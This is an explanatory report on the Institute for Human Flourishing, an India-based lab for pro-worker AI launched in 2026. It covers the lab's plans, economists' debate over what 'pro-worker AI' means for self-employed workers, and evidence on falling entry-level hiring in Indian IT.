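# The Institute for Human Flourishing, an India-based lab for pro-worker AI

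## What is the Institute for Human Flourishing, and what was launched in September 2026?

The Institute for Human Flourishing (IHF) is a research and policy lab headquartered in India. It studies how artificial intelligence can raise workers' incomes and widen their choices, especially for workers whom AI might otherwise harm or bypass. Ravi Venkatesan, an Indian business executive, founded it. Urvashi Aneja, who has spent her career on technology policy, is its chief executive. Its named funders are two American organizations, the Rockefeller Foundation and Schmidt Philanthropies, which handles the giving of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

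IHF made its first public appearance in New York on 23 September 2026, during the week when world leaders met there for the United Nations General Assembly. Most public information about it comes from a press release The Rockefeller Foundation issued that day, *As World Leaders Gather at the UN, a New Research Action Policy*. According to the foundation, the audience included philanthropists, policymakers and employers, and a panel discussed how AI can spread opportunity instead of concentrating it. The New York launch fits the founders' aim for the institute's work to reach beyond Indian farmers and artisans to people in other countries whose jobs AI is unsettling.

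The plan has three parts. A Livelihoods Lab will run live demonstrations of people working with AI in real organisations and publish every finding, whatever the result. An AI and Jobs Observatory will track how workers experience AI and build an Index of Human Flourishing. *India-based research policy lab launched at UNGA to promote pro-worker AI* (2026), a Press Trust of India wire report published by Business Standard, described the index as a measure of agency, dignity, capability and economic security. Through its policy work, the institute will turn findings into playbooks that others can copy, and will press governments to make good outcomes for workers the default.

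### The case for the institute

According to the release, institutions, more than the technology, will determine how AI affects economies, and countries such as India face dangers that rich countries do not. Entry-level jobs in IT and outsourcing, which many families rely on to enter the middle class, are becoming scarcer. Exporting on the strength of cheap labour is also getting harder, because automation holds wages down. But the institute's main rationale is another claim: "The larger risk is a missed opportunity." Nearly 90% of India's workers are informal, and AI could help a great many of them, but investment goes to large firms instead. On this account, the AI itself is already good enough, and the obstacle is diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday work.

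IT and BPO jobs are jobs in software services and in business process outsourcing, which is support and back-office work that one firm does for another. For example, a foreign bank might pay a company in Bengaluru to write its code, answer its customers or process its documents. Down To Earth's *India's challenging AI predicament* cites NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, which counts 7.5 to 8 million people in technology services and 2 to 2.5 million in customer service. Other counts put outsourcing jobs at more than five million. Even the highest of these figures add up to less than 3% of a workforce of some 500 million.

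Informal work is work without a written contract, social insurance or legal protection. In India, this includes most self-employed people, such as farmers and market stall owners, and many who work for others. In *Artificial Intelligence and Social Transformation*, a policy paper for the Indian economics think tank EGROW Foundation, Gupta and Singh (2026) point out that India has no substantial unemployment insurance, so when informal work fails, a family can lose its only income with nothing to replace it.

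Estimates of how many people this describes vary widely. The release gives "nearly 90%", while Gupta and Singh give 71.7% of the workforce, or nearly 360 million people. They attribute that share to the International Labour Organization and to FICCI, an Indian business federation. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025) gives 490 million, about 130 million more than Gupta and Singh.

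Gupta and Singh do not explain the gap. Much of it probably comes from choices that statisticians make before they start counting. They can count enterprises or they can count jobs: a clerk without a contract at a registered company has an informal job in a formal enterprise, and only a count of jobs will pick the clerk up. They must also decide what to do about farming, where almost everybody works informally and which some counts leave out. Rough arithmetic shows how far the farms alone can move the answer. Gupta and Singh put agriculture at about 250 million workers, half of the total. Suppose that all of them work informally, and 72% of everybody else. The national share is then about 86%, not far from the figure in the release. (This is only an illustration. Gupta and Singh apply their 71.7% to the whole workforce, farms included.)

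Better records would settle some of this, but India's workforce surveys and its registers of informal workers are kept in separate systems, according to *Labour Transition To Broader Adoption Base*, an NDTV Profit opinion piece on AI policy. The labour ministry's register, e-Shram, holds just over 310 million names, fewer than any of the estimates. The definition matters in practice for IHF because farmers come first in the foundation's list of people whom AI could help, and by the arithmetic above, a count without them would miss more than half of India's informal workers.

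Informal workers outnumber IT and BPO workers by more than twenty to one, whichever estimate is used, so by headcount it is easy to see why the founders rank the missed opportunity above the lost office jobs. *AI policy must take into account democratic bargain*, a November 2026 column in The Indian Express, makes the case for worrying about the smaller group because much other employment depends on IT professionals as customers, so damage to their jobs would spread well beyond them. Losing a job also leaves a worker worse off than before, whereas a farmer whom AI never reaches is no worse off than last year unless competitors who have it take the farmer's market. Calling the missed opportunity the "larger" risk therefore assumes that the possible gains are big and within reach, which the release presents as a premise.

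The foundation also gives no evidence for its remark about large firms. It cites no figure and does not say whether it means investment in AI companies, spending by companies on AI, or both. The Press Trust of India's wire report left out both this remark and the claim about a missed opportunity. It described a lab meant to ensure that AI creates economic opportunities for workers, a purpose hardly anyone could object to. The report is only a few paragraphs long, so the omissions may just reflect a lack of space, but they made the institute seem milder in Indian newspapers than in the American release.

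Two more terms recur throughout IHF's announcements. Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do, as when a chatbot takes over a call-centre agent's calls. Augmentation means using a machine to make a person better at a task or able to do a new one, as when a weaver who writes no English produces an English catalogue. The same tool can do both at once. If the weaver used to pay a translator, the tool also automates the translator's work.

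### The founder, the chief executive and the July proposal

Venkatesan, the institute's founder, has a background in large companies. *India's AI Moment*, an essay by Shalini Urs dated 28 July 2026 that grew out of an interview with him, lists the organisations he has led: Cummins India, which makes engines; Microsoft India; Bank of Baroda, a big state-owned bank; and the Global Alliance for Mass Entrepreneurship (GAME), which he chairs. Urs also writes that he has served on the board of the Rockefeller Foundation, one of the institute's two funders, but gives no dates.

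GAME's work gives a clearer picture of IHF than the corporate posts do. GAME works with micro-enterprises, very small businesses that often consist of one person or a family. It wants to help millions of them do somewhat better, whereas most programmes for entrepreneurs look for a few start-ups that might grow fast. Venkatesan told Urs that GAME is already trying out AI tools with nearly 100,000 micro-enterprises owned by women. The owners use AI to write product descriptions, make pictures, translate, set prices and build online catalogues, mostly through WhatsApp and increasingly by voice in Indian languages. He said that work that took weeks now takes hours.

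That is a founder's account of his own organisation's project, and it concerns time. Urs gives no figures for sales or income and doesn't compare the women with similar women who didn't have the tools. The account does explain the confidence in the September release, since Venkatesan believes he has seen augmentation happen among the kind of people IHF wants to help, and on a scale few research projects reach.

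According to Urs, Venkatesan worries mainly about what he calls the mobility ladder, the routes by which people end up better off than their parents. For several decades the IT industry was India's best example. Young people from modest homes went to engineering college, learned to program, found jobs and moved into the middle class. Entry-level tasks such as routine coding, customer support and document work are among those that AI does most easily. Venkatesan does not expect markets to fix this on their own. He argues that companies will want the productivity gains and, without incentives or safeguards, may keep most of them and leave workers and governments to pay for retraining. He also borrows the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that researchers have long judged AI by how well it imitates people, and have therefore steered it towards replacing them.

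As a remedy, he proposed to Urs creating an Institute for Human Flourishing, a "national capability centre" that would bring together government, universities, industry, philanthropy and civil society. It would help businesses manage changes in their workforce, help small enterprises adopt AI, support entrepreneurs and promote responsible AI. He also wanted public AI infrastructure open to everyone, modelled on UPI, the payments system that lets Indians send money by phone at almost no cost.

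The institute existed eight weeks later, so the planning must have been well advanced when Urs published. But the lab launched in New York in September differs from the centre planned in July. It will mostly produce evidence by running demonstrations, publishing results and tracking workers over time, whereas the centre would mostly have delivered services and brought parties together. Its scope has also widened from India to vulnerable workers everywhere. Urs describes keeping the ladder standing as the defining problem of India's AI policy, and that ladder is largely made of IT jobs, but in the release those jobs are the lesser worry. Neither Venkatesan nor the foundation appears to have explained the change publicly. It may reflect the funders' interests, Aneja's influence, or just the difference between an interview and a press release.

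Aneja's background fits the September version better than the July one. According to her IIT Madras profile, *Urvashi Aneja*, she founded and directs Digital Futures Lab, a research collective that studies how new technologies affect societies in India and other poorer countries. She previously founded Tandem Research, which she directed from 2017 to 2021, and was a fellow at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. She has a doctorate in politics and international affairs from Oxford. She advises governments and companies on how to govern AI, and leads several international projects on its responsible use in low- and middle-income countries.

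She has also argued in public for something close to the Livelihoods Lab's method. *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, Digital Watch's summary of another launch, reports that she opened the event by saying that organisations in poorer countries can see risks that laboratory tests of AI systems miss, because they are present where people use the systems. IHF would apply that idea to livelihoods and look for benefits as well as harms. Her record is in research and policy, and the profile mentions no large field trial of the sort that would show whether a tool raised anybody's income, so the institute will need people who have run such trials.

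### How far the Indian government is behind it

In the subtitle of its release, the Rockefeller Foundation describes IHF as "backed by" itself, Schmidt Philanthropies and the Government of India. Further down, it says only that "the Government of India's Expert Group on Human Flourishing" has formally endorsed the institute's establishment. The Press Trust of India used the weaker wording, reporting two philanthropic backers and an endorsement from the Expert Group.

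Government backing usually suggests money, staff, access to data or an official role, none of which an endorsement has to include. There is no public sign so far that IHF has received any of these from the Indian state. The warmest official comment came from S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). He welcomed the launch and said that rigorous evidence on AI and livelihoods, particularly in the informal economy, "complements the government's efforts under the IndiaAI Mission", the national AI programme. Officials speak this way about friendly outside bodies. On this evidence, the subtitle overstates the government's support, and IHF is more fairly described as a privately funded institute with official goodwill.

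It is also unclear who gave the endorsement. No order setting up an Expert Group on Human Flourishing appears to be public, nor does a list of its members or the name of its convener. Indian ministries do publish such details: a MeitY order lists the members of the expert committee that advises the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), an inter-ministerial body created in April (Rediff, *India Forms AI Governance Body to Steer National Strategy*, 2026). Krishnan chairs that committee by virtue of his post, and its members include a professor from IIT Madras, where Aneja holds a research fellowship. The institute's leaders evidently have some connection to the people who make AI policy in Delhi, but that committee is separate from the Expert Group. Until somebody publishes the Expert Group's membership and terms, outsiders cannot judge what authority it has or whether anyone connected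 with IHF sits on it.

By early December 2026, ten weeks after its launch, IHF did not appear to have a website and had published no staff list, budget or first project. The wire report of 24 September seems to be the last news coverage it received. This silence is not evidence of trouble in such a new organisation, but outsiders cannot yet tell which organisations will host the Livelihoods Lab's demonstrations, which workers the observatory will follow, or how much money there is for either. The November column in The Indian Express called for a national AI and Work Observatory to track entry-level hiring, wages, retention and promotion, which is close to what IHF said in September it would build.

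## What does "pro-worker AI" mean when so many workers are self-employed?

The headline in Business Standard presented IHF as a lab to promote "pro-worker AI", a phrase three MIT economists had defined seven months earlier. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) uses it for technologies that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". Most of the paper's examples are people with employers, such as aircraft mechanics, electricians and patent examiners. Many of the people IHF wants to reach have no employer who could replace them or give them a raise. IHF does not appear to have published its own definition, so this section considers how well the economists' definition fits a farmer or a tailor.

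### Work as a set of tasks

The definition builds on a model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats every product as the result of a set of tasks. A shirt, for example, requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and selling. Either a person or a machine can do each task.

In the model, tasks lie along a line of length one that ends at a point N, ordered so that people's advantage over machines grows towards N. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, workers' share of the income is N − I. Automation raises I and shrinks that share, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But cheaper machines also have a productivity effect, raising the industry's output and with it the demand for the tasks that people still do.

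The total that employers pay for labour is the industry's income multiplied by the workers' share, so whether it rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. In an industry with an income of 100, of which workers get 60%, total pay is 60. If automation cuts their share to 50% and income rises to 130, total pay rises to 65. If income rises only to 105, total pay falls to 52.5, even though the industry has become more productive.

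Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry more about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which displace people and save little money, than about brilliant machines. How much a machine saves depends on the wage it replaces, which matters a good deal for India. A chatbot that costs 14,000 rupees a month would save a company 1,000 rupees a month if it replaced a clerk on 15,000, and 186,000 if it replaced a clerk on 200,000. Both clerks would lose their jobs, but only the second company would have much money left to expand. Where wages are low and labour is plentiful, automation is more likely to reduce the total demand for workers.

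New tasks have the opposite effect. They raise N, which increases both the industry's income and the workers' share of it, so demand for labour always rises. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement. It can offset displacement by machines, as it did when American farming mechanised. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, workers' share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. Yet demand for labour rose across the economy, because industry was growing and creating many new kinds of job. In the three decades to 2017, when Acemoglu and Restrepo's American data end, displacement was stronger than before and reinstatement weaker.

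The model does not determine how a rise in total pay divides between more jobs and higher wages. In a country with many people short of work, more of the rise would probably go into jobs. A bigger difficulty for India is that Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude self-employment income from their measurements, because it is hard to say how much of a shopkeeper's earnings is pay for her labour and how much is the return on her shop. This omission is modest in the United States, but it leaves out a large part of India's workforce.

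Acemoglu and colleagues use this model to sort technologies by their effect on workers. They classify only technologies that create new tasks as "unambiguously pro-worker". Automation does not meet their definition. Tools that make people faster at what they already do are "ambiguous", because the extra output may push prices down. Expertise-levelling tools, which let less skilled people do what only experts could do before, are also ambiguous, because the experts lose what the newcomers gain.

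This is awkward for IHF because its founder's best example of AI helping workers falls in a category that Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call pro-worker without knowing more. Venkatesan's other organisation, GAME, is trying out AI tools with women's micro-enterprises. As Urs describes them, the tools let an owner do work that once took a marketing agency, a designer or a translator. That makes them expertise-levelling almost by definition.

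### Why markets might favour automation

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) describes the danger as a loss of bargaining power. Workers can insist on a share of what a business earns as long as it cannot produce anything without them. Once machines can do the same work, the workers depend on whoever controls the machines and have no way to improve their position, which is the trap of the title. Brynjolfsson also thinks automating existing work creates less value than making new things possible, since most of the value created since ancient times has come from things that did not exist then. If the ancient Greeks had automated all the work of their day, they would have had plenty of leisure, but they would still have used clay pots and treated illness with bloodletting.

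Companies might choose the smaller gain partly because it is easier to get. A manager who replaces a person with a machine in an existing task does not have to redesign the business, and can measure the saving. Acemoglu and colleagues add a second motive, which is to weaken workers' bargaining power. If only a company's own staff know how to make its hit product, they can hold out for high pay, so managers gain by making them replaceable. Managers may do this even with a machine that lowers total output, as long as shareholders' larger share more than makes up for the loss.

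The big AI companies have learned to sell automation to large firms, and many of their researchers regard artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people at everything, as the field's highest goal. At a panel that MIT Sloan reported on, Acemoglu called that ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI". Expectations can also sustain this focus on automation. ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) summarises a newer paper of his, in which businesses plan for automation tools because they expect nothing else on the market, and technology companies build them because they expect no demand for anything else.

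*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a similar deadlock that arises from workers' spending. A firm that automates does without a fraction d of its ℓ workers. Rehiring them would cost dℓw, where w is the wage, and would bring in κM, where M is the size of the local market and κ is the gain for each unit of it. But M depends on local pay. When most firms keep their workers, the market is large enough to make doing so profitable. Once most have automated, the market is smaller, and a firm that rehired alone would lose money, though it would profit if the others rehired too. For intermediate values of d, both situations are stable. The result is theoretical and concerns firms, but it also matters to a self-employed tailor, because she sells to the people those firms pay.

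Venkatesan shares this worry about markets, but the evidence that they favour automation is weaker than the theory. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotes. In *AI and the Future of Work in India*, Kumar and Narayanan want the Indian government to subsidise augmentation because they expect companies to neglect it, yet they cite a study by the AI company Anthropic that classed 57% of the tasks in its sample as augmentation. That study, from early 2025, looked at how people used one chatbot, so it cannot show what companies were building or buying.

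Most of these motives apply only where there is an employer. A self-employed tailor has no employer who could raise profits by making her replaceable. Few developers build software for her because she can pay almost nothing for it, while a bank can pay a great deal. This problem is closer to IHF's complaint about a missed opportunity than to the Turing Trap.

### A tailor with no employer

Suppose a tailor works alone and sells 10 garments a week at a margin of 100 rupees each, so she earns 1,000 rupees. (All the figures here are invented.) She gets an AI tool that cleans up her phone pictures, writes descriptions in Hindi and English, and lists the garments online. Orders rise to 12 and she earns 1,200 rupees, so far a clear case of augmentation.

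But the tool is cheap, and other tailors get it too. They cut their prices to win orders, and the margin falls to 80 rupees. She still sells 12 garments but now earns 960 rupees, less than the 1,000 she made before the tool, for sewing a fifth more garments. The gain goes to the buyers, who pay 20 rupees less per garment. She would break even at a margin of about 83 rupees, which is 1,000 divided by 12. If a tool raises orders by a fraction g, she is worse off when her margin falls by more than g/(1 + g), which is a sixth for a 20% rise in orders.

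The example assumes she keeps all 12 orders, which rather favours the tool. She can do so only if online selling brings in buyers who would not otherwise have bought from these tailors. If it only moves the same buyers from one tailor to another, she is back to 10 orders at the lower margin. On the other hand, she may have been selling through a trader who kept 30 rupees on each garment, and the tool may let her sell without him.

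| Situation | Orders | Margin per garment (rupees) | Weekly earnings (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Only she has it | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Rivals have it, and it brings new buyers | 12 | 80 | 960 |
| Rivals have it, and it brings no new buyers | 10 | 80 | 800 |
| Rivals have it, it brings new buyers, and she no longer needs the trader | 12 | 110 | 1,320 |

So the trader can matter more than the tool. CIOL's *The Digital Bridge*, an opinion piece in the Indian trade press, describes millions of informal workers as dependent on exploitative local intermediaries. If that is right, the situation in the last row could be common. It is also fragile, because if the online marketplace starts to charge her 30 rupees a garment, she is back at 960 with a different middleman. Brynjolfsson's warning about dependence on whoever controls the technology then applies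 to her, with the marketplace in the employer's place.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare two phone assistants for low-paid workers. One coaches cleaners with disabilities through their work, and Amazon uses the other to hire, monitor and drop delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and that the difference lies in what the owner wants from it.

How far the margin falls depends on how easily others can follow her. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites work by Autor and Neil Thompson, which finds that automating the expert part of a job lets more people do it and lowers its pay, while automating the inexpert part does the opposite. For a tailor who knows little English, writing an English listing was the expert part of selling online, and it kept most of her rivals out. A bookkeeping tool would save her time and be less likely to bring in new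 competitors.

On this account, the best tool would help her do something new, such as cutting a blouse to fit from photographs that a customer sends from another city. Her rivals would eventually learn to do that too. Acemoglu and colleagues foresee this problem with their favourite example, an imaginary tool that retrains aircraft mechanics to work on spacecraft, but write that such competition "worries us less". A mechanic on an American salary can probably cope with that competition, but for someone who earns 1,000 rupees a week, how long the advantage lasts may be the most important thing to know about the tool.

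The gap between 1,200 and 960 also affects what IHF can learn from its demonstrations. A trial that gave the tool to a handful of tailors would find the 1,200 and miss the 960. (What real studies have measured is the subject of a later section.)

### Can anyone steer it?

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition contradicts itself. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he argues that an ability is worth a lot when few people have it, so a tool that spreads the ability will tend to make it worth less. He compares this to mass education, which ended the large advantage that people who could read and write once had, but which nobody calls bad for workers.

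Acemoglu and colleagues had already conceded much of this, which is why they refuse to call expertise-levelling unambiguously good. Their main example is ride-hailing, where apps such as Uber removed the need to know a city's streets. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. (The paper's main text gives the growth in drivers as around 60%, which does not match these counts from its endnotes.) Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, though they accept that the newcomers gained and now vastly outnumber the old drivers.

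An institute for India's informal workers could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. Most of the people it wants to help are newcomers with little scarce expertise to lose, so they will more often gain when AI narrows gaps in skill. Artisans are an exception. A weaver whose patterns are known across the district has a scarce skill that a cheap design tool could make ordinary.

Gans's other complaint, that nobody can predict what a technology will do to workers, is stronger. Acemoglu and colleagues offer five real examples of pro-worker AI but do not report what happened to pay in any of them. They say that no wage data exist for the electricians' tool. They call the patent examiners' search tool pro-worker only tentatively, because it might just save labour. They list the teachers' assistant among tools already in the field, but say in an endnote that it does not exist yet. They are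 helping to develop it and plan to test it first in a large Indian state.

The most convincing of the five is also the closest to self-employment. A Chinese delivery platform added a text-to-speech chatbot for couriers with impaired hearing, who had been getting worse reviews because they could not phone customers. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers, who tended to have more experience, went on to outperform the others. Someone who knew about the obstacle could have guessed that the chatbot would work, but it is much harder to guess whether a general-purpose tool will.

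Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that complements and substitutes, which are easy to tell apart in theory, are "trickier" in practice. He therefore avoids picking technologies and favours broad measures, such as training and tax incentives, that leave the market to find the tools that help people. IHF proposes instead to try tools out. This answers Gans's objection only if the institute tests tools before promoting them and drops those that fail. Trials would also help with the deadlock over expectations. According to ETV Bharat, Acemoglu's newer paper recommends demonstrations that prove the approach works, so that businesses start to ask for such tools. Governments can also change what people adopt. Acemoglu and colleagues recall that American subsidies and penalties took electronic health records from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all of them in under a decade, though these records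 were a product everyone could already describe.

Automation makes things cheaper, so a government that held it back to protect workers would be asking customers to pay for the protection. In India many of those customers are themselves informal workers, who might do better with a cheap automated service than with a human expert they cannot afford. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that they don't object to automation as such, and that a tool which makes workers more productive also benefits customers. This answers the objection to subsidies for new tools, but not to restrictions on old ones. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* quotes Ajay Agrawal and co-authors as saying that "One worker's automation is another's augmentation". The tailor's listing tool, for example, helps her because it automates translation and product photography, and a rule that protected translators from AI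 would take it away from her.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) goes further and calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and undertested. On this view, people should ask who keeps the wealth that automation creates, and leave the design of the machines alone. The argument partly applies to the self-employed. No change to the design of the listing tool would stop the tailor's rivals from cutting their prices. Lower marketplace fees, or a tailors' cooperative that sold under one name, might leave her with more of the gain. But design still decides whether she can use the tool at all, for instance whether it works when she speaks Bhojpuri, so it seems wrong to give up on design altogether.

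The remaining objection is that a tool that helps a worker today may learn enough to replace her later. *Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a video from April 2026 of hundreds of garment workers in Gurugram, near Delhi, sewing with cameras strapped to their heads. The recordings were meant to help train robots, and some of the workers got little or no extra pay for making them. These workers are factory employees, but the result also matters to a self-employed tailor, who has no employer to dismiss her but could be undersold by a factory. This happened to Britain's handloom weavers, many of whom had their own small workshops. Their earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century.

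Acemoglu and colleagues answer that AI will do better as a partner than as a replacement, because an automatic system has to be right nearly all the time, while an assistant only has to be useful. They also believe that artificial general intelligence is a long way off, and that it would be foolish to plan only for that future. The planning advice seems sound even if the forecast is wrong. The reliability argument weakens as models improve, and they have been improving fast. It has probably weakened most for work done entirely on a screen, such as writing the tailor's listings. Her sewing is safer as long as robots handle cloth poorly.

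## Is AI reducing entry-level jobs in Indian IT and outsourcing?

Graduate hiring in Indian IT is far below its 2022 peak, so IHF is right that entry-level jobs have become scarcer. AI is probably one of the causes. But much of the fall happened before companies widely used AI tools, and the industry as a whole still employs more people each year. There is less evidence on call centres and back offices than on software.

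These jobs matter to Venkatesan because they are the first rung of his mobility ladder. Urs describes his fear as a "mobility collapse", in which entry-level jobs disappear before anything replaces them and young people stop believing that studying will help them get ahead. Indian graduates reach technical work largely through campus placements, according to *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026). Colleges organise the placements, and each company screens the students in its own way. A company can therefore cut entry-level jobs without dismissing anybody, by hiring fewer students.

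India has few other routes into better jobs. Much of its job growth between 2018 and 2025 was in agricultural self-employment and low-skill work outside farming, according to *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which used the national labour force survey.

### Headcount and graduate hiring

The five largest IT services companies are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. Indian financial years end in March, so FY26 means the year to March 2026. A dash marks a missing figure.

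| Period | Industry workforce | Net change at the five largest firms | Graduates hired across the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY21 | – | +87,000 | – |
| FY22 | – | +270,000 | 600,000 |
| FY23 | – | +84,000 | – |
| FY24 | 5.67 million | −70,000 | – |
| FY25 | 5.80 million | +13,000 | 120,000 |
| FY26 | 5.95 million | −7,000 | – |
| April to September 2026 | – | +16,000 to +19,000 | – |

The workforce totals are estimates by Nasscom, the industry's trade body, reported by Reuters in *India’s technology sector to expand 6% to $315 billion in fiscal 2026* (Suresh and Ishwarbharath, 2026). The graduate numbers are from the staffing firm Xpheno, as reported by Business Today (2026). The changes at the five firms up to FY24 are from Outlook Business' *TCS Layoffs Signal Collapse of IT Sector’s Traditional Talent Pyramid*, and the next two changes are from Business Standard's *How to embrace AI*.

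Newspapers report different figures for how many employees Indian IT companies added in the latest half-year. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* gives the lower figure, 16,055. The quarterly numbers in Free Press Journal's *Indian IT Giants Add 14,000 Employees In Q2* add up to 19,398, although the article prints a total of 24,398. Most of the remaining gap comes from Tech Mahindra, which is reported to have added either 1,928 or 5,446 people between July and September.

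In FY26, the industry added some 135,000 jobs while its five largest companies shrank slightly. But headcount is a poor measure of entry-level hiring. TCS took on about 42,000 graduates that year, according to People Matters' *TCS adds 4,258 employees, onboarded 10,000 freshers in Q2*, and still ended it with 23,460 fewer people. A company that loses about 13% of its staff a year, as TCS does, has to recruit heavily just to stay the same size, and new graduates' prospects depend on how many of those openings go to beginners.

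| Graduates hired | FY23 | FY24 | FY26 | April to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | – | – | 42,000 | 24,000 |
| Infosys | over 50,000 | 11,900 | 20,000 | about 12,000 |
| Wipro | – | 22,000 | about 7,500 | 1,000 |
| HCLTech | – | – | over 11,000 | 6,136 (from July only) |

Infosys made its deepest cut to entry-level hiring in FY24, when it stopped campus hiring for a couple of quarters, Analytics India Magazine reported. Its hiring has since recovered to less than half its old level. Wipro's hiring has kept falling, though the company plans to hire more in the second half of FY27. TCS doesn't fit the pattern of falling entry-level hiring very well. It usually takes about 40,000 graduates a year, but in April it expected to take 25,000 in FY27, according to Business Standard's *Top 5 IT cos' net hiring down for FY26; uncertainties to continue*. By the end of September it had nearly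 reached that number.

Total headcount has also risen at most of these firms. TCS went from 584,519 people in March 2026 to 598,056 in September. Infosys had 328,594 in its *Integrated Annual Report 2025-26* and 332,542 six months later, according to Mint's *Infosys headcount rises by 4,480 in Q2FY27, freshers hiring crosses 8,000*. HCLTech lost 3,292 people between April and June, its sharpest fall in at least five quarters, according to webindia123's *HCLTech's workforce declines by 3,292 in the April-June quarter* (2026). It then added 6,450. Only Wipro shrank in the September quarter, losing 6,716 people.

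The companies' staff are getting older. At Infosys, people aged 30 and below made up at least two-thirds of the workforce until FY18 and 50.7% in FY26, the lowest share in 15 years, according to Outlook Business. Slower growth would age a workforce whatever its cause, so this confirms that entry-level hiring has fallen but doesn't show why. Some students who get offers then wait to start work. In March 2026, nearly 1,000 people with offers from Tech Mahindra still had no joining letter, Business Today reported.

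### Studies of AI and hiring

Most managers in the industry say they have been hiring less since AI arrived. For *AI and Jobs* (2026), Mishra, Kedia and colleagues surveyed 651 respondents at IT companies in ten Indian cities between November 2025 and January 2026, with support from OpenAI. Hiring had fallen since their company introduced AI, according to 65% of respondents, while 24% said it had risen. Over the previous two years, 55% had seen entry-level employment fall at their company and 35% had seen it rise. For mid-level staff, 42% reported growth and 25% a decline. When asked which roles AI was phasing out across the industry, respondents named data entry and clerical work 227 times and entry-level programming 95 times.

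Mishra and colleagues nevertheless subtitled their report *This Time Is No Different*. They argue that AI mostly complements technical staff, because demand had grown most for the occupations that respondents rated as most exposed to AI, such as software developers and statisticians. That comparison covers only 14 occupations and does not separate junior from senior developers. They acknowledge in a footnote that companies may also be applying AI wherever demand is already rising fastest. The survey records the direction of change but not its size, so a firm with 80 employees counts as much as one with 80,000. Its entry-level question covered what had changed in two years, but not whether AI was the reason.

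Company accounts give weaker evidence than managers do. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) follows 13 listed Indian IT firms from FY2010 to FY2025 and scores each by the share of its business that language models could do. After 2022, yearly net hiring dropped from 8.3% to 3.1% at the high-exposure firms but stayed near 7.7% at engineering-research firms, which have low scores. In the main statistical model, which adjusts for lasting differences between firms and for shocks common to all of them, the effect shrinks to about 0.4% less hiring for each standard deviation of exposure, with a wide margin of error. It grows to about 4% and becomes statistically significant when the analysis uses only the better-quality data, but with 13 firms, one or two unusual ones can determine such a result.

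The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* uses a database of 28 million job listings from 2020 to 2025 to compare occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Adverts for call-centre agents fell 24% relative to adverts for machine operators, whose work AI barely affects. According to another World Bank summary, monthly listings fell by around 20% for the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily replace, and entry-level workers were among the worst hit.

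These results are hard to interpret because the bank reports that the drop began immediately after ChatGPT's release. Employers can hardly have replaced their call-centre agents within weeks. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation, but it is more likely that these occupations were already declining for another reason.

The best evidence that AI itself reduces junior hiring comes from foreign multinationals. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies 5,414 firms with headquarters in the Americas or Europe that already stored their code on GitHub, a Microsoft platform, and reviewed their GitHub contracts on a fixed schedule. When GitHub launched its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for companies in January 2023, firms with an early review tended to buy it sooner because their lawyers and purchasing staff were already meeting. The schedules were set before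 Copilot existed, so review dates should be unrelated to firms' hiring plans, which makes comparing firms by review date almost as good as comparing them after a random draw.

A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review, and it hired 7.6% fewer technical workers. If the whole difference comes from the firms that bought Copilot early because of the review, their technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Hiring of experienced engineers did not clearly change, and neither did the number of people leaving. Junior hiring in jobs with less coding, such as cybersecurity, held up. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring is unlikely to help sell it.

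This is the pattern Venkatesan fears, but Raymond and Dillon could not establish that it holds in India. Among the 4,509 firms with staff there, the central estimate is that technical hiring in India fell 6% after a review, compared with 3% at home. The margin of error for the Indian figure runs from a fall of a third to a rise of a third. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. Today's agents can carry out whole tasks, so the effect may have grown since.

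AI does not always affect beginners the most. Copestake and co-authors studied adverts on India's largest jobs site from before generative AI and found that workplaces adopting machine learning advertised fewer other jobs, with the drop mainly in skilled, managerial and analytical roles. In October 2026 Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs were exceeding replacement hiring, particularly among people with five to twelve years' experience, in work such as manual testing and software maintenance. She blamed AI for reducing the routine part of these jobs.

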